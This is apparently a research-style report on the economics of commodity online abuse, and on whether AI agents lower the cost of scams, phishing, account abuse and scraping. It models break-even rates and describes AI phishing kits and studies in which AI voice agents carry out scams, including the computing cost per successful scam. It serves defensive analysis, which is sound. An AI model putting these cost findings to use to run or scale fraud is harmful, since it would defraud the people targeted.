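# Measuring How Much AI Agents Cut the Cost of Scams, Account Abuse and Scraping

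## What commodity online abuse is and how it is organised

Commodity online abuse is high-volume, low-value abuse of people or websites, done mostly with tools and services that anyone can buy. Examples include scam text messages about unpaid road tolls, fake accounts that advertise counterfeit handbags, and programs that copy a website's pages after the owner has tried to keep them out. A single attempt on one target usually earns nothing, so offenders make their money by making a great many attempts. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC, 2022) similarly defines commodity attacks as "high-volume, low-sophistication" attacks, usually phishing and other scams, that often reach citizens and small businesses. Phishing is the use of fake messages or websites to trick people into handing over passwords, card numbers or money.

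Much of the work in this kind of abuse is writing messages, answering people, filling in forms and keeping accounts active. AI agents now do similar work in ordinary business. They are language models that use tools such as a browser, a phone line or a chat account to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Whether agents make abuse cheaper, and whether cheaper abuse means more of it, depends on how offenders already work and what they already pay.

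### Where the boundary lies

"Commodity" describes the tools as well as the volume. NCSC's *Common cyber attacks* (2016) defines commodity capabilities as those that attackers can find openly on the internet and use fairly easily, and bespoke capabilities as those that they develop for a particular purpose, with more specialist knowledge. The tools alone don't determine whether an attack counts as commodity abuse, though, because skilled intruders also use off-the-shelf tools first, and a bespoke technique can become a commodity within days of its discovery.

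The choice of victim is a better test. Some attackers go after as many people or machines as possible and don't care whose they are. Others want something from one particular organisation and may spend months preparing. State espionage and targeted intrusion are of the second kind, so they fall outside commodity abuse. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, is harder to classify because NCSC counted its indiscriminate spread as an untargeted attack in 2016 but listed ransomware separately from commodity attacks in 2022. This report excludes ransomware used against chosen firms.

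Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* draws the same boundary in economic terms, sorting attacks by how their cost grows. In a scalable attack, cost grows more slowly than the number of people attacked, so doubling the targets adds very little cost. In a non-scalable attack, cost is proportional to the number of targets, or C(N) ∝ N. Mass phishing is scalable, while studying one finance director to write that person a convincing email is non-scalable. The related paper *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* explains that scalable attacks reach orders of magnitude more people, so an attacker who spends effort on each target has to find unusually valuable ones to make up the difference.

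Commodity abuse is mostly, but not entirely, scalable. Herley's example is the "Nigerian" scam, which starts with a mass mailing that costs almost nothing per recipient and then turns into slow, one-to-one manipulation of whoever replies.

### Fraud, account abuse and scraping

Fraud takes money from people by deceiving them. The road-toll text is a typical example. A driver gets a message, apparently from the local toll operator, about an overdue fee. The link leads to an imitation of the operator's website, where the driver types in a card number, and the offenders use it to buy things. The security news site Krebs on Security (2025) traced many such messages to customers of Lighthouse, a phishing kit (a ready-made package of fake web pages and the software to run them). Lighthouse has more than 600 templates imitating over 400 organisations. Google sued the people behind it in November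 2025 and alleges that it has had more than a million victims in 120 countries.

Account abuse is the misuse of user accounts on websites. It includes registering fake accounts in bulk, taking over a real person's account, claiming a new-customer bonus many times, and demanding refunds for goods that arrived. An ordinary case is a person who opens fifty accounts with a food delivery company to collect fifty welcome discounts. Scammers also use accounts to commit other kinds of fraud. According to heise online's *Google sues phishing cartel*, years-old Gmail accounts are traded on the black market, and scammers use them to set up advertising accounts for fake websites.

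Scraping is the automated copying of web pages, and much of it is lawful. Search engines, price-comparison sites and many academic researchers depend on it. Here it counts as abuse when the scraper gets round a control meant to keep automated visitors out, such as a login, a cap on requests or a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to tell people from programs), or when it gathers personal data for use in fraud. Whether scraping is illegal is a separate question, which depends on the country, the material and how a court interprets the facts. In its *Complaint* (2025), the discussion site Reddit accuses Perplexity, an AI search company, and three other firms of "industrial-scale, unlawful circumvention of data protections". If the allegations are true, some of the biggest unwanted scrapers are identifiable companies, whose costs are very different from those of a lone scammer.

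### From hobbyists to rented services

In the 1980s and early 1990s, a tiny number of fairly skilled enthusiasts committed most cybercrime. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how these enthusiasts gathered on bulletin boards, built their own tools and tried to break into corporate and government networks, often with surprising success. In the 1990s, the web brought in many newcomers, known as "skids", who ran tools that other people had written and had little idea how they worked.

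Cybercrime became a service industry through customer support. Crime tools were hard to use, so buyers paid for help setting them up, and sellers eventually found it more profitable to charge for access to the tool and the help as a package. The result is cybercrime-as-a-service, the sale or rental of ready-made parts of a crime. Zeus, a program for stealing from online bank customers that appeared in 2007, went through this change in a few years. Its sellers first charged several thousand dollars a copy. Then the source code leaked, which ended the market for the program itself, and people in the trade began to charge a monthly fee for configuring and maintaining it (Collier, Clayton and colleagues, *Cybercrime is (often) boring*).

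Thomas, Huang and colleagues, in *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, divide the resulting economy into profit centres, which bring in money from victims, and support centres, which sell supplies to other criminals. In their example, a spammer wants to sell replica handbags to Twitter users. The spammer buys fake accounts from a bulk supplier, who has already paid others for internet addresses, CAPTCHA solving and phone verification. Other sellers provide the web address and hosting. An affiliate programme takes the order, charges the card, arranges delivery and pays the spammer a commission for bringing in the buyer. Early spammers had to do all of this themselves, including warehousing and customer service.

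Every supplier in this chain depends on money from the person who buys the handbag, so cheaper fake accounts are valuable only while handbags still sell. An affiliate programme may sign up hundreds or thousands of sellers, most of them ineffective, but it pays commission only to those who bring in sales. Replacing a failing affiliate with an AI agent would save the programme almost nothing, because the affiliate already bears the cost of failing.

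It is uncertain how much of cybercrime works this way. Thomas and colleagues left open whether most criminals had started buying components from others, and cautioned that researchers mainly see the ones who trade on forums. Van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues found specific examples in the literature but a much poorer understanding of the whole.

The division of labour is easiest to see today in phishing kits. In its complaint over Lighthouse, Google describes one group that develops the software, another that supplies lists of targets, a third that provides the means to send texts in bulk, a fourth that turns stolen card details into money, and a fifth that runs the support channels and recruits. (Google sued under American racketeering law, which gives it a reason to stress how closely these groups cooperate.) In June 2026 it filed a second suit, against the alleged operators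 of a kit called Outsider. The Washington Examiner's *Google sues suspected AI scam network* (2026) describes Outsider as a service for criminals with little or no technical expertise, whose operators used AI tools including Google's own Gemini. A subscription cost $88 a week or $200 a month, according to eWeek's *Google Lawsuit*. Mascellino's *Outsider Phishing Kit Survives Takedown With 700 New Pages* (2026) reported new output from the kit after a disruption led by Google.

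### The office work of cybercrime

Renting out parts of a crime creates a lot of administration. Collier and colleagues held eleven interviews with people who help run "booters", services that knock websites or rival gamers offline for a fee, and searched an archive of 25 cybercrime forums and chat sites. The interviewees mostly described spending their time on maintenance and support. They rented and configured servers, moved when a hosting company threw them out, and answered customers whose payments failed or who didn't understand the product. On the forums, moderators read and approved posts by hand and dealt with abuse reports, either unpaid or for small sums, often around $20 a month.

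People get bored with this work. One chat user wrote, "I had a Mirai botnet but got bored n deleted it", referring to a network of hijacked devices. Competent server managers are scarce, and a booter that loses one can quickly lose its reputation and customers too.

According to Collier and colleagues, operators did not automate such rote work long ago partly because many groups could buy technology but lacked the skill to build it into their routine. Their other evidence points to a second cause. The services depend on legitimate companies, such as payment firms and hosts, that keep shutting them down, so the same chores recur. A capable agent might well remove the first obstacle, but it would do much less about the second. It would also save little in wages, since a moderator costs $20 a month, so the gain would have to come from reliability or from growing without having to find more people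 willing to do tedious work.

That second possibility deserves more attention because Hughes and colleagues regard this dull logistical work, from administration to cashing out (turning the proceeds into money the offender can spend), as a key barrier to growth for many criminal businesses. Lighthouse's sellers advertise "300+ front desk staff worldwide", who mainly support fraud and cash-out. The figure is a sales claim, but it suggests that customers worry about getting this support.

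### What an agent adds to scripts and bots

Hughes and colleagues point out that most forms of cybercrime are already highly automated, or rely on ready-made code, templates and fraud scripts, or both. A script, in the programmer's sense, is a fixed list of instructions that a computer carries out the same way every time. A bot is a script that runs unattended, often while posing as a human user. Both are very cheap to run, but when a website changes its layout or a victim asks a question that nobody planned for, they fail until a person repairs them or takes over.

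An agent chooses its next step as it goes. Hughes and colleagues describe how this works in coding agents. Developers train a language model to produce requests for action, such as "read this file" or "write this file", as well as ordinary text. Surrounding software carries out each request and returns the result to the model, which then produces another request. With a browser or a chat account in place of the files, the same loop can deal with an unfamiliar page or an unexpected reply. However, every step uses paid computation, and the same starting point can lead to different results. For a task that never varies, a script that already works will usually remain the better choice.

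Suppose, for illustration, that a scripted mailing costs $500 to set up and a tenth of a cent per message, that a person costs $5 per conversation with a target, and that an agent costs 10 cents per conversation. Reaching 10,000 targets then costs $510 by script, $50,000 by hand and $1,000 by agent. Reaching 20,000 costs $520, $100,000 and $2,000. The agent's cost doubles with the number of targets, as the human's does, so the attack remains non-scalable in Herley's strict sense. But the agent lowers the cost of each target, perhaps by enough to make it worth approaching people who were not worth a human scammer's time.

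*Microsoft and Coinbase probe leads to arrest of crooks behind 'EvilTokens'* (Roberts, 2026) describes a phishing kit that rented for $100 to $300 a month and included an AI "analyst". Once a customer had broken into a company's email, the analyst identified who controlled payments and where fraud was most likely to succeed. A person used to have to do this research on each target. An investigator at Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange that helped take the kit down, said that it "completely obliterates the barrier to entry". That claim is hard to reconcile with Light Blue Touchpaper's *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, a summary of the booter research that predates ChatGPT, which says the skill barrier had already fallen to near zero because novices could rent what they needed.

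Investigators traced about $1.1 million paid to the kit's operators from more than 700 cryptocurrency addresses between October 2025 and June 2026. That is an average of at most about $1,570 an address, or roughly five months' rent at the top price if the payments were subscriptions. This suggests a real business with hundreds of customers, but it doesn't show how much more those customers stole with the AI analyst than they would have with an ordinary kit.

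Hughes and colleagues describe two ways this could develop. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", one person with a "crime-gang-in-a-box" automates most of what a chain of suppliers does now. In "Vibercrime", AI helps with some coding and chores while the business models stay the same. Their forum data, which end in December 2025, showed little disruption, but agents have improved a good deal since then. They also distrust laboratory demonstrations as a guide, because a method that works for researchers with time and money may be no better for a criminal than a cheap script that already does the job.

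The dispute is therefore about two questions. The first is which of an attacker's costs (labour, skill, or access to accounts and websites) AI agents lower, and by how much. The second is what evidence, beyond the fact that a model can do the task, would show that real attackers have benefited from AI agents.

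## What an attack costs: cost per attempt, cost per success and break-even

An attacker makes money when the few successful attempts bring in more than all the attempts cost. Whether that happens depends on five quantities. N is the number of attempts, each of which is one try at one target, such as one message thread or one login. The success rate, p, is the share of attempts that work. The yield, v, is the money the attacker keeps from one success after laundering costs. The cost per attempt, c, covers every expense that grows with the number of attempts. The fixed cost, F, is what the attacker pays once regardless of volume, for example to build a fake website.

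### The profit equation

N attempts produce N·p successes, which bring in N·p·v. The attempts themselves cost N·c. Subtracting that and the fixed cost gives

profit = N(p·v − c) − F

The part in brackets is the average gain from one attempt. If it is negative, twice as many attempts lose twice as much. The gain is positive when p is greater than c/v, the break-even success rate. An attacker who spends $1 per attempt and keeps $100 per success needs more than one success in 100 attempts. With a success rate of 2%, the average gain is $1 per attempt, and a set-up cost of $5,000 takes 5,000 attempts to recover.

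The cost per success is all spending, including spending on failed attempts, divided by the number of successes, or c/p + F/(N·p). If the same attacker makes 10,000 attempts and 200 succeed, each success costs $50 in attempts and $25 in set-up, a total of $75 against a yield of $100. Cost per success is the number to use when comparing two methods, because the method with cheaper attempts may succeed less often. If one in 10,000 messages works at 10 cents each, and one in 50 works at $1 each, a success costs $1,000 in messages by the first method and $50 by the second.

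### A spam campaign measured from inside

Outsiders rarely see p. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues measured it in *Spamalytics* (2008) by infiltrating Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. They ran eight machines that relayed orders from Storm's operators to the infected computers, and changed the links in some of the messages passing through. Anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the pharmacy site that Storm was advertising. The researchers sent no extra spam to the public and took no payments. A visitor who tried to check out got an error page, and they counted the attempt as a sale.

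Over 26 days, Storm tried to send 347,590,389 of these pharmacy messages. Mail servers accepted about 82.7 million, people visited the site 10,522 times, and 28 visitors tried to buy. That makes p about one in 12.4 million. The orders came to $2,731.88, or roughly $98 each. A spammer advertising someone else's pharmacy keeps about half in commission, so v is about $49. For c, Kanich and colleagues used anecdotal reports that spam senders charged a little under $80 per million messages, or about $0.00008 each.

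Break-even is therefore one sale in about 610,000 messages, and the campaign's sales rate was a twentieth of that. A spammer renting the service would have paid about $27,800 to earn less than $1,400, at a cost per success of nearly $1,000. Even if the service had charged only for messages that mail servers accepted, the cost would have been about $6,600. Twenty-eight sales is a small sample, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain so wide a gap, and some of the 28 might never have completed a real payment.

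Yet Storm kept sending, and Kanich and colleagues suggest that its owners ran the pharmacy campaign themselves and so paid no rental price. In the equation, c would then be close to zero and nearly all the cost would be F, which they guessed to be the wages of two or three good programmers. They estimated that they had seen about 1.5% of the network, and that all of it, sending continuously, would sell around $3.5 million of pills a year. If they are right, the campaign was very profitable for Storm's owners but would have lost money for a renter sending the same messages with the same success rate.

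They also warn against applying their success rates to other campaigns. Even within Storm, a separate mailing that tricked people into running a program succeeded about 47 times as often per message as the pharmacy one. But even if better wording had doubled p, the renter would still have lost about $25,000.

### What one cheaper item can save

The cost of an attempt has four main parts:

- Labour is the time of the people who write, answer and click.
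- Access cost is what the attacker pays for accounts, phone numbers, internet addresses and passed checks before an attempt can start.
- Computing is the price of running software, including any AI model.
- Cash-out is the cost of making the proceeds spendable.

Computing can cost very little. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) reports that generating one personalised phishing email costs $0.002 to $0.004. For cash-out, the launderer takes a cut only when money arrives, so that cut comes out of v, while the expense of keeping bank accounts or recruits ready belongs in c or F. If a victim pays $100 and the launderer takes 40% (an invented figure), v is $60, and an attacker who spends $1 per attempt needs a success rate of 1.67% instead of 1% to cover that spending.

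Suppose one item makes up a share s of total cost, and AI cuts that item's cost by a fraction r. The item's cost falls from s to s(1 − r) while everything else still costs 1 − s, so the new total is 1 − s·r and the saving is s·r. With invented figures, a 90% cut in an item that makes up 30% of cost saves 27% of the total. The item is then only about 4% of the remaining cost, so further cuts hardly matter, and even making it free would bring the total saving to only 30%.

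Real data on cost shares is hard to find. Krebs on Security (2012) reported researchers' findings on SpamIt and Rx-Promotion, two programmes that paid spammers commission to advertise online pharmacies. The sponsors paid 30–40% of revenue to the spammers, about 7% to suppliers, 11–12% for shipping and 10% for card processing, and kept around 20% as profit. That leaves roughly 11–22% of revenue for everything else. If software had done all of the rest at no cost, the sponsors' costs would have fallen by between 14% and 28%. Cheaper spamming might also have let them negotiate lower commissions, but that concerns how the sponsors and spammers divide the gain.

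The ceiling helps in interpreting large claims about AI. Schneier on Security's *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* puts the cost reduction from automating the whole phishing process at more than 95%, with equal or better success rates. That process has five phases, from collecting targets to sending and improving the emails, and doesn't include turning stolen passwords into money. If those phases were 40% of an attacker's total cost (again an invented figure), a 95% cut would save 38% of the total. For some schemes, labour is already a small share of the cost. Hughes and colleagues found that many online money-making schemes earn so little per unit that they needed automation to be profitable even before language models arrived.

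A small saving can still change behaviour. For the attacker with a $1 cost per attempt and a $100 yield per success, the 27% cut lowers the break-even success rate from 1% to 0.73%. At a success rate of 1.5%, profit per attempt rises 54%, from 50 cents to 77 cents. At 0.8%, a loss of 20 cents per attempt becomes a gain of 7 cents, so the scheme becomes worth running.

The s·r formula also assumes that the attacker keeps doing the same things in the same amounts. An attacker who has been rationing labour because it is expensive will use more of it once it is cheap.

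### Why a scammer would want fewer replies

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, describes this kind of rationing in the Nigerian scam, where sending the emails is nearly free but handling the replies takes labour. Herley calls targets who reply but back out at the last step false positives, because they take up the attacker's time and pay nothing. A ridiculous story about millions stuck in West Africa makes most readers delete the email, so the few who answer are unusually likely to pay. More believable wording would bring in more replies and more payers but, in his account, less profit.

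His model assumes that a fraction d of people would pay if the scammer worked on them. Working on everyone is profitable only if d is greater than the break-even rate, c/v. (Herley writes this rate as C/(G + C), where G is the gain after costs.) When payers are rarer than that, the scammer has to choose targets using imperfect signs of who would pay, and misses many real payers in order to avoid people who wouldn't.

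Herley gives the example of a scammer who, shown one payer and one non-payer, picks the payer 90% of the time, and who gains nine times as much from a success as a failure costs. If 10% of people would pay, the scammer does best by working on 82% of the payers and 18% of everyone else. If 1% would pay, the best shares are 34% of the payers and 1.3% of everyone else. A tenfold drop in the number of payers therefore cuts the number of victims by a factor of 24.

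An agent moves c the other way. The table uses invented figures for 10,000 people who would answer a believable email, and assumes each one who pays yields $500.

| People who reply | Share who pay | Payers | Profit at $20 a conversation | Profit at $1.20 | Profit at $0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 very trusting | 10% | 10 | $3,000 | $4,880 | $4,980 |
| 900 doubtful | 1% | 9 | −$13,500 | $3,420 | $4,320 |
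| 9,000 sceptical | 0.1% | 9 | −$175,500 | −$6,300 | $2,700 |

At $20, the price of a human conversation in this example, the break-even success rate is 4% and only the trusting group is profitable, so the scammer wants an email that puts off the other 9,900 people. At 20 cents, the break-even rate is 0.04%, all three groups are profitable, and total profit rises from $3,000 to $12,000. Saved labour on the original 100 people accounts for $1,980 of that increase, and the other $7,020 comes from people the scammer used to avoid. The sceptical group is unprofitable again at the middle price, which represents an agent that still needs $1 of accounts and phone numbers per conversation.

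Herley's own model gives a similar result. He considers a scammer who ranks payers above non-payers 95% of the time, gains 20 times the cost of a failure from each success, and faces one payer in every 10,000 people. He calculates that this scammer's best strategy reaches 6.5% of payers. If a conversation costs a hundredth as much, the same formula gives 68%. Among a million people, victims rise from about 6 to 68, and non-payers contacted rise from about 60 to about 32,000.

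Those non-payers still lose time and attention. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. When scam conversations cost less to run, the time and attention lost can grow much faster than the amount stolen.

### Whether the premises hold

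Schneier and Raghavan (2023), in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, applied Herley's argument to language models a few months after ChatGPT appeared. They argued that the time it takes to persuade victims limits scams, that models would remove this limit, and that subtler scams could catch many more people than emails from a supposed king of Nigeria did. This was a forecast, without data, and the evidence for its premises is uneven.

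One is that scammers really do filter. Herley's evidence is a website that catalogues scam emails, where 51% mention Nigeria and another 34% mention other West African countries. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that he has no figures on which emails succeed. The Nigerian story may be what beginners use by default, while a few scammers with better stories make most of the money. The objection weakens the explanation of the emails but not the arithmetic. Whenever conversations are costly and few people pay, selective scammers do better than unselective ones, whether or not they planned to be selective.

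The argument also depends on agents persuading about as well as people do. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) reports that in a seven-day study, 46% of participants complied with a request from an AI agent, compared with 18% for a human operator. Complying with a task in a study is much easier than sending money to a stranger, so this is good evidence about trust but weaker evidence about p.

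Squire (2026), in *I Do Intend to Deliver*, had ten models play a marketplace seller who asks for a delivery fee in advance on free furniture. The same model played the buyer. Buyers paid in 61% of 1,200 conversations, and the computing for both sides cost about 2.5 cents per payment. When the model playing the seller complied, credulous buyers paid 89% of the time and cautious buyers 92%, but guarded buyers, who wanted to know who the seller was, paid 21% of the time. If people behaved like this, agents would get payments from many people besides the most gullible. But the instructions told buyers to want the furniture and specified what would persuade them to pay, and Squire does not treat the rates as comparable to those of real people. The cost of the conversation is the more useful result, because it depends much less on how realistic the buyers are.

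Agents might also be able to tell who will pay. The scammer in the table doesn't need to know this at 20 cents a conversation, since every group is profitable, but does at $1.20, because the scammer then loses money on the 9,000 sceptics. Herley thought this knowledge was hard to get, because a scammer learns what payers look like by finding them, and when payers are rare there are too few to learn from. He suggests that a very accurate method might need hundreds of examples. At one payer per 10,000 conversations, finding 300 takes 3 million conversations, which would cost $60 million at $20 each and $600,000 at 20 cents. A large operation could afford the lower figure, but a small one still could not. No one seems to have measured whether agents pick out payers better than human scammers do. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) models scammers who use agents to screen out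 fake victims, but the model is theoretical.

Herley proposed making scams less profitable by adding decoys, plausible targets who will never pay. In *Send to which account?* (2025), AI decoys played this role in 2,638 conversations with human scammers. In the table, 200 decoys who passed as trusting replies would turn the human scammer's $3,000 profit into a $1,000 loss, but would cost the agent-run scam only $40. Decoys that only waste time therefore lose most of their effect when agents handle the conversations at low cost. They would do more damage by exposing the accounts that receive the money, if banks then closed those accounts, because an agent-run scam still needs a way to collect payments.

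### Costs that are easy to miss

An attacker pays for failed attempts before the first success, and a small operator may run out of money first. Herley describes an attack that costs $20 per try and works on average once in 1,000 tries. After 1,000 tries, the attacker has spent $20,000 and still has a 37% chance of having found no victim. Someone who starts with $10,000 has about a 60% chance of going broke before finding one. At 20 cents a try, the same $10,000 buys 50,000 tries, and that risk practically disappears. Cheaper attempts may therefore help poorly funded attackers more than the average saving suggests.

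The choice of model also matters because some models fail more often than others. In Squire's test, the computing cost per payment was under half a cent for four of the models and about 13 cents for Claude Opus 5.5, which usually agreed to let the buyer pay on delivery.

Account bans raise the cost of access, which list prices leave out. If an account costs $2 and lasts for 40 conversations, it adds 5 cents to each. If heavier use gets it banned after four, it adds 50 cents, more than the whole cost of the agent's conversation in the table. (These prices are invented.) Defenders can act quickly against busy senders. Kanich and colleagues found that 81% of the infected computers reporting deliveries to them appeared on a widely used blacklist. Those added after they started sending were typically added within an hour and a half. Squire's experiment left out access costs, but a real scam also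 needs a marketplace listing, an account that survives moderation and a way to move the money.

Someone also has to supervise the agent. At $6 an hour, spending three minutes checking each conversation costs 30 cents, again more than the conversation itself. Checking one in 20 lowers the average to 1.5 cents per conversation, but any errors in the other 19 go uncaught. Squire's results include errors an operator would want to catch. For example, one model refused all 120 conversations, and another broke off 55 to warn the buyer.

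The risk of arrest is the hardest cost to estimate. Herley treats it as negligible for internet attackers, and for many it may be, but people have been arrested over EvilTokens, the phishing kit with an AI analyst. The risk adds a cost per attempt equal to the chance that an attempt leads to arrest multiplied by what the attacker would lose. With an invented chance of one in 100,000 and a loss worth $50,000 to the attacker, that is 50 cents per attempt. Using an agent doesn't reduce this cost, except perhaps by replacing accomplices who might talk, and a scam that contacts a hundred times as many people gives that many more a reason to report it.

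## The difference between uplift and a capability demonstration

Uplift is the improvement in an attacker's results that AI causes, compared with the best alternative the attacker would otherwise use. Measuring it therefore requires results both with the AI and with that alternative. Suppose an AI caller costs an attacker $40 per success. If the attacker's current method costs $60 per success, switching saves a third. If it costs $30, the attacker is better off keeping it, even if the AI caller works well.

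### Capability, adoption and harm

Reports of AI-enabled crime often give evidence of capability, adoption or harm rather than uplift. A capability demonstration shows that a system can do a task, without comparing it to what attackers already do. Evidence of adoption shows that criminals use the system, and evidence of harm shows that victims have lost more. A scammer who switches from copying a free template to having a chatbot write the messages has adopted AI, but gains nothing if the same number of people pay. Uplift doesn't always lead to more harm either, because a scammer who saves on wages may keep the money.

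Criminals can buy AI callers. *AI Meets Voice Phishing* (2026), from the email security company Abnormal AI, describes ATHR, a criminal platform that bundles email lures, AI voice agents and pages for stealing passwords, and sells for $4,000 plus 10% of profits. The security company Group-IB found a module for AI phone calls in a phishing service that rents by the week in Mexico, and says its makers designed it to replace human operators. These sellers evidently expect customers to want AI callers, but the ATHR price covers the whole bundle, and neither company compares a customer's earnings with and without the AI. Help Net Security's *AI platform ATHR makes voice phishing a one-person job* adds that ATHR sends victims' calls to either a human operator or an AI agent. Because ATHR's sellers take a share of profits, they have good reason to track which of the two earns more, and criminals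 may therefore hold the best data on uplift.

Uplift can be a higher success rate, a lower cost or both. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines "efficacy uplift" as the expected probability of success with AI divided by the probability without it. This ratio leaves out cost, which matters a great deal in commodity abuse. Suppose a human caller succeeds on 4% of calls at $4 each, and an AI agent succeeds on 2% of calls at 40 cents each. The efficacy uplift is only 0.5, but the average cost per success is $20 for the agent and $100 for the human.

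### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is a similar idea used in policy debates. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define it as the extra risk that open-weight models create beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. An open-weight model has public parameters, so users can run it without the developer's checks. Kapoor and colleagues asked whether publishing such models makes society less safe, and thought that researchers kept disagreeing because they were answering different parts of the question.

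Their framework has six steps. The analyst names the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have, then describes the existing risk and the existing defences. The analyst next gives evidence of what the model adds to that risk, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining assumptions and uncertainties. For phishing emails, the existing defences include filters that work whether a person or a model wrote the message, so better writing might help an attacker less than expected.

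Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete. One of the six, a 2023 study of personalised phishing by Julian Hazell, did not address existing defences, evidence of marginal risk, or uncertainty. Kapoor and colleagues stressed that an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed, but it can't by itself show that open models increase risk. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, which open models had made much easier for non-experts to produce.

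*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools.

### What the attacker would otherwise use

A study of attackers' costs needs to compare AI agents with the best option a particular attacker already has, which in commodity abuse is usually a bought kit, a cheap worker or a plain script. This baseline is narrower than society's existing risk.

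Few toll-text scammers hire web developers, so an agent's saving should be measured against what they use instead. Suppose an agent can build a convincing fake payment page for $5 of computing and a developer charges $1,000 (both figures are invented). The agent is 99.5% cheaper than the developer. But scammers can rent a kit such as Outsider for $88 a week, so the agent saves them at most $83 a week, and its page comes without the kit's updates and support. For filling in a form that never changes, the agent should be compared with a cheap script.

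The same experiment can show a large uplift or none, depending on the baseline. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, divided 101 people into four groups and sent each group a different kind of phishing email. Generic emails got 12% of recipients to click a link, compared with 54% for personalised emails by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails with some human help. A spammer who now sends generic emails would gain 42 percentage points by switching to AI. A criminal who already employs an expert would gain no clicks but would save the cost of the expert. With about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 20 points between the AI and the experts. The spammer is the more relevant case for commodity abuse, but a scammer still needs several more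 steps to turn a click into money.

Debt collection provides a rare comparison of AI and human callers based on real payments. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese lender that used both to chase late payments. In one experiment, the lender randomly assigned some borrowers to AI callers for the first few days, after which people took over, and others to human callers throughout. By the fifth day overdue, the AI had collected 12 percentage points less of the overdue amount than the human callers. Even after subtracting the human callers' pay, the AI was less cost-effective, except on smaller debts, where it matched them. The AI callers, used between 2021 and 2023, followed scripts and sounded obviously synthetic, so the result is weak evidence about current agents. It does show that an almost free caller can be less cost-effective than a paid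 one if it brings in less money, and that this disadvantage may disappear when each target is worth little, as in commodity abuse.

### One demonstration in detail

Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) provided early and much simpler evidence in *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*. They connected GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can hold spoken conversations, to a web browser and gave it instructions for five scams on the Texas attorney general's list. In each, the agent talked to a "victim" while operating real websites, and the researchers checked whether it completed the scam, for example by logging in to an account or transferring money.

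Fang and colleagues ran each scam five times, and nine of the 25 runs (36%) succeeded. They put the average cost at under $0.75 per successful scam, counting only the computing for runs that worked. They did not publish the cost of failed runs, so the table below uses the cost of a successful run for those too. The table also gives the hourly pay at which a human caller would cost the same, assuming that the caller takes as long as the agent's successful calls did and always succeeds with such a cooperative victim.

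| Scam | Successes in five runs | Cost of a successful run | Cost per success, failures included | Equivalent hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptocurrency transfer | 2 | $0.12 | $0.30 | $9 |
| Stealing a Gmail login | 3 | $0.28 | $0.47 | $15 |
| Stealing an Instagram login | 2 | $0.19 | $0.48 | $22 |
| Bank transfer | 1 | $2.51 | $12.55 | $247 |
| Fake tax official, gift card | 1 | $0.17 | $0.85 | $36 |

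The 25 runs cost about $16.35 in total, or $1.80 per success. That is still cheap, but the bank transfer accounts for more than three-quarters of the spending and only one success. The bank transfer estimate is also very uncertain, because one success in five runs is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 72%. That range puts its cost per success between roughly $3.50 and $500.

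For the bank transfer, almost any human caller would have been cheaper. The comparison is closer for the other four scams, because a person is also paid while waiting between calls and an idle agent costs nothing. If waiting took up nine-tenths of a shift, the hourly wage at which a person would cost the same as the agent would fall to $1.50 for the Gmail scam and about $25 for the bank transfer.

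The larger problem is that the researchers played the victims themselves, and played them as credulous, so the 36% is the agent's chance of finishing the job once somebody has agreed to cooperate. Fang and colleagues said they were testing the actions and not the persuasion. An attacker has to find a cooperative person first. If one call in 100 reaches such a person and each of the other 99 costs 5 cents (both invented figures), the Gmail scam costs $8.70 per success instead of 47 cents, and nearly all of that is spent on finding the victim.

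Several other costs fall outside the calculation:

- lists of phone numbers to call, and the phone service itself
- building the agent, which took 1,051 lines of code, and maintaining it as websites change
- replacing banned accounts, supervising the calls and cashing out, including any transfers that a bank reverses

Fang and colleagues anticipated doubts about the low success rate. They called their results a lower bound for future agents, because better browser tools would help and the underlying models were improving quickly. In many of the scams, most failures came from mishearing, such as getting a spoken password wrong, which engineers can fix. This argument is convincing about the agent's ability to finish the task, but the study also didn't test whether the agent could persuade a victim, count the cost of receiving stolen money or compare the agent with a human caller. Better website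 navigation wouldn't fill those gaps.

### Voice agents since 2024

Later studies filled some of these gaps. For *Sounds Vishy*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) built a phone agent that called 240 paid participants playing employees of an invented company. Of these, 52% disclosed something they should have kept secret, including 77% of those given no warning about the risks and 33% of those given the strongest warning. Each call cost about 39 cents, including about 3 cents for phone service, so each success cost between $0.50 and $1.16 with failures counted. This is a much better cost estimate than the one from 2024, and it suggests that leaving out phone charges made little difference there. About 82% of participants said afterwards that they had suspected an AI at once or within a few exchanges, so an agent doesn't have to pass for a person to get information out of people. However,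 an invented company's password is easy to give away, and the study had no human callers for comparison.

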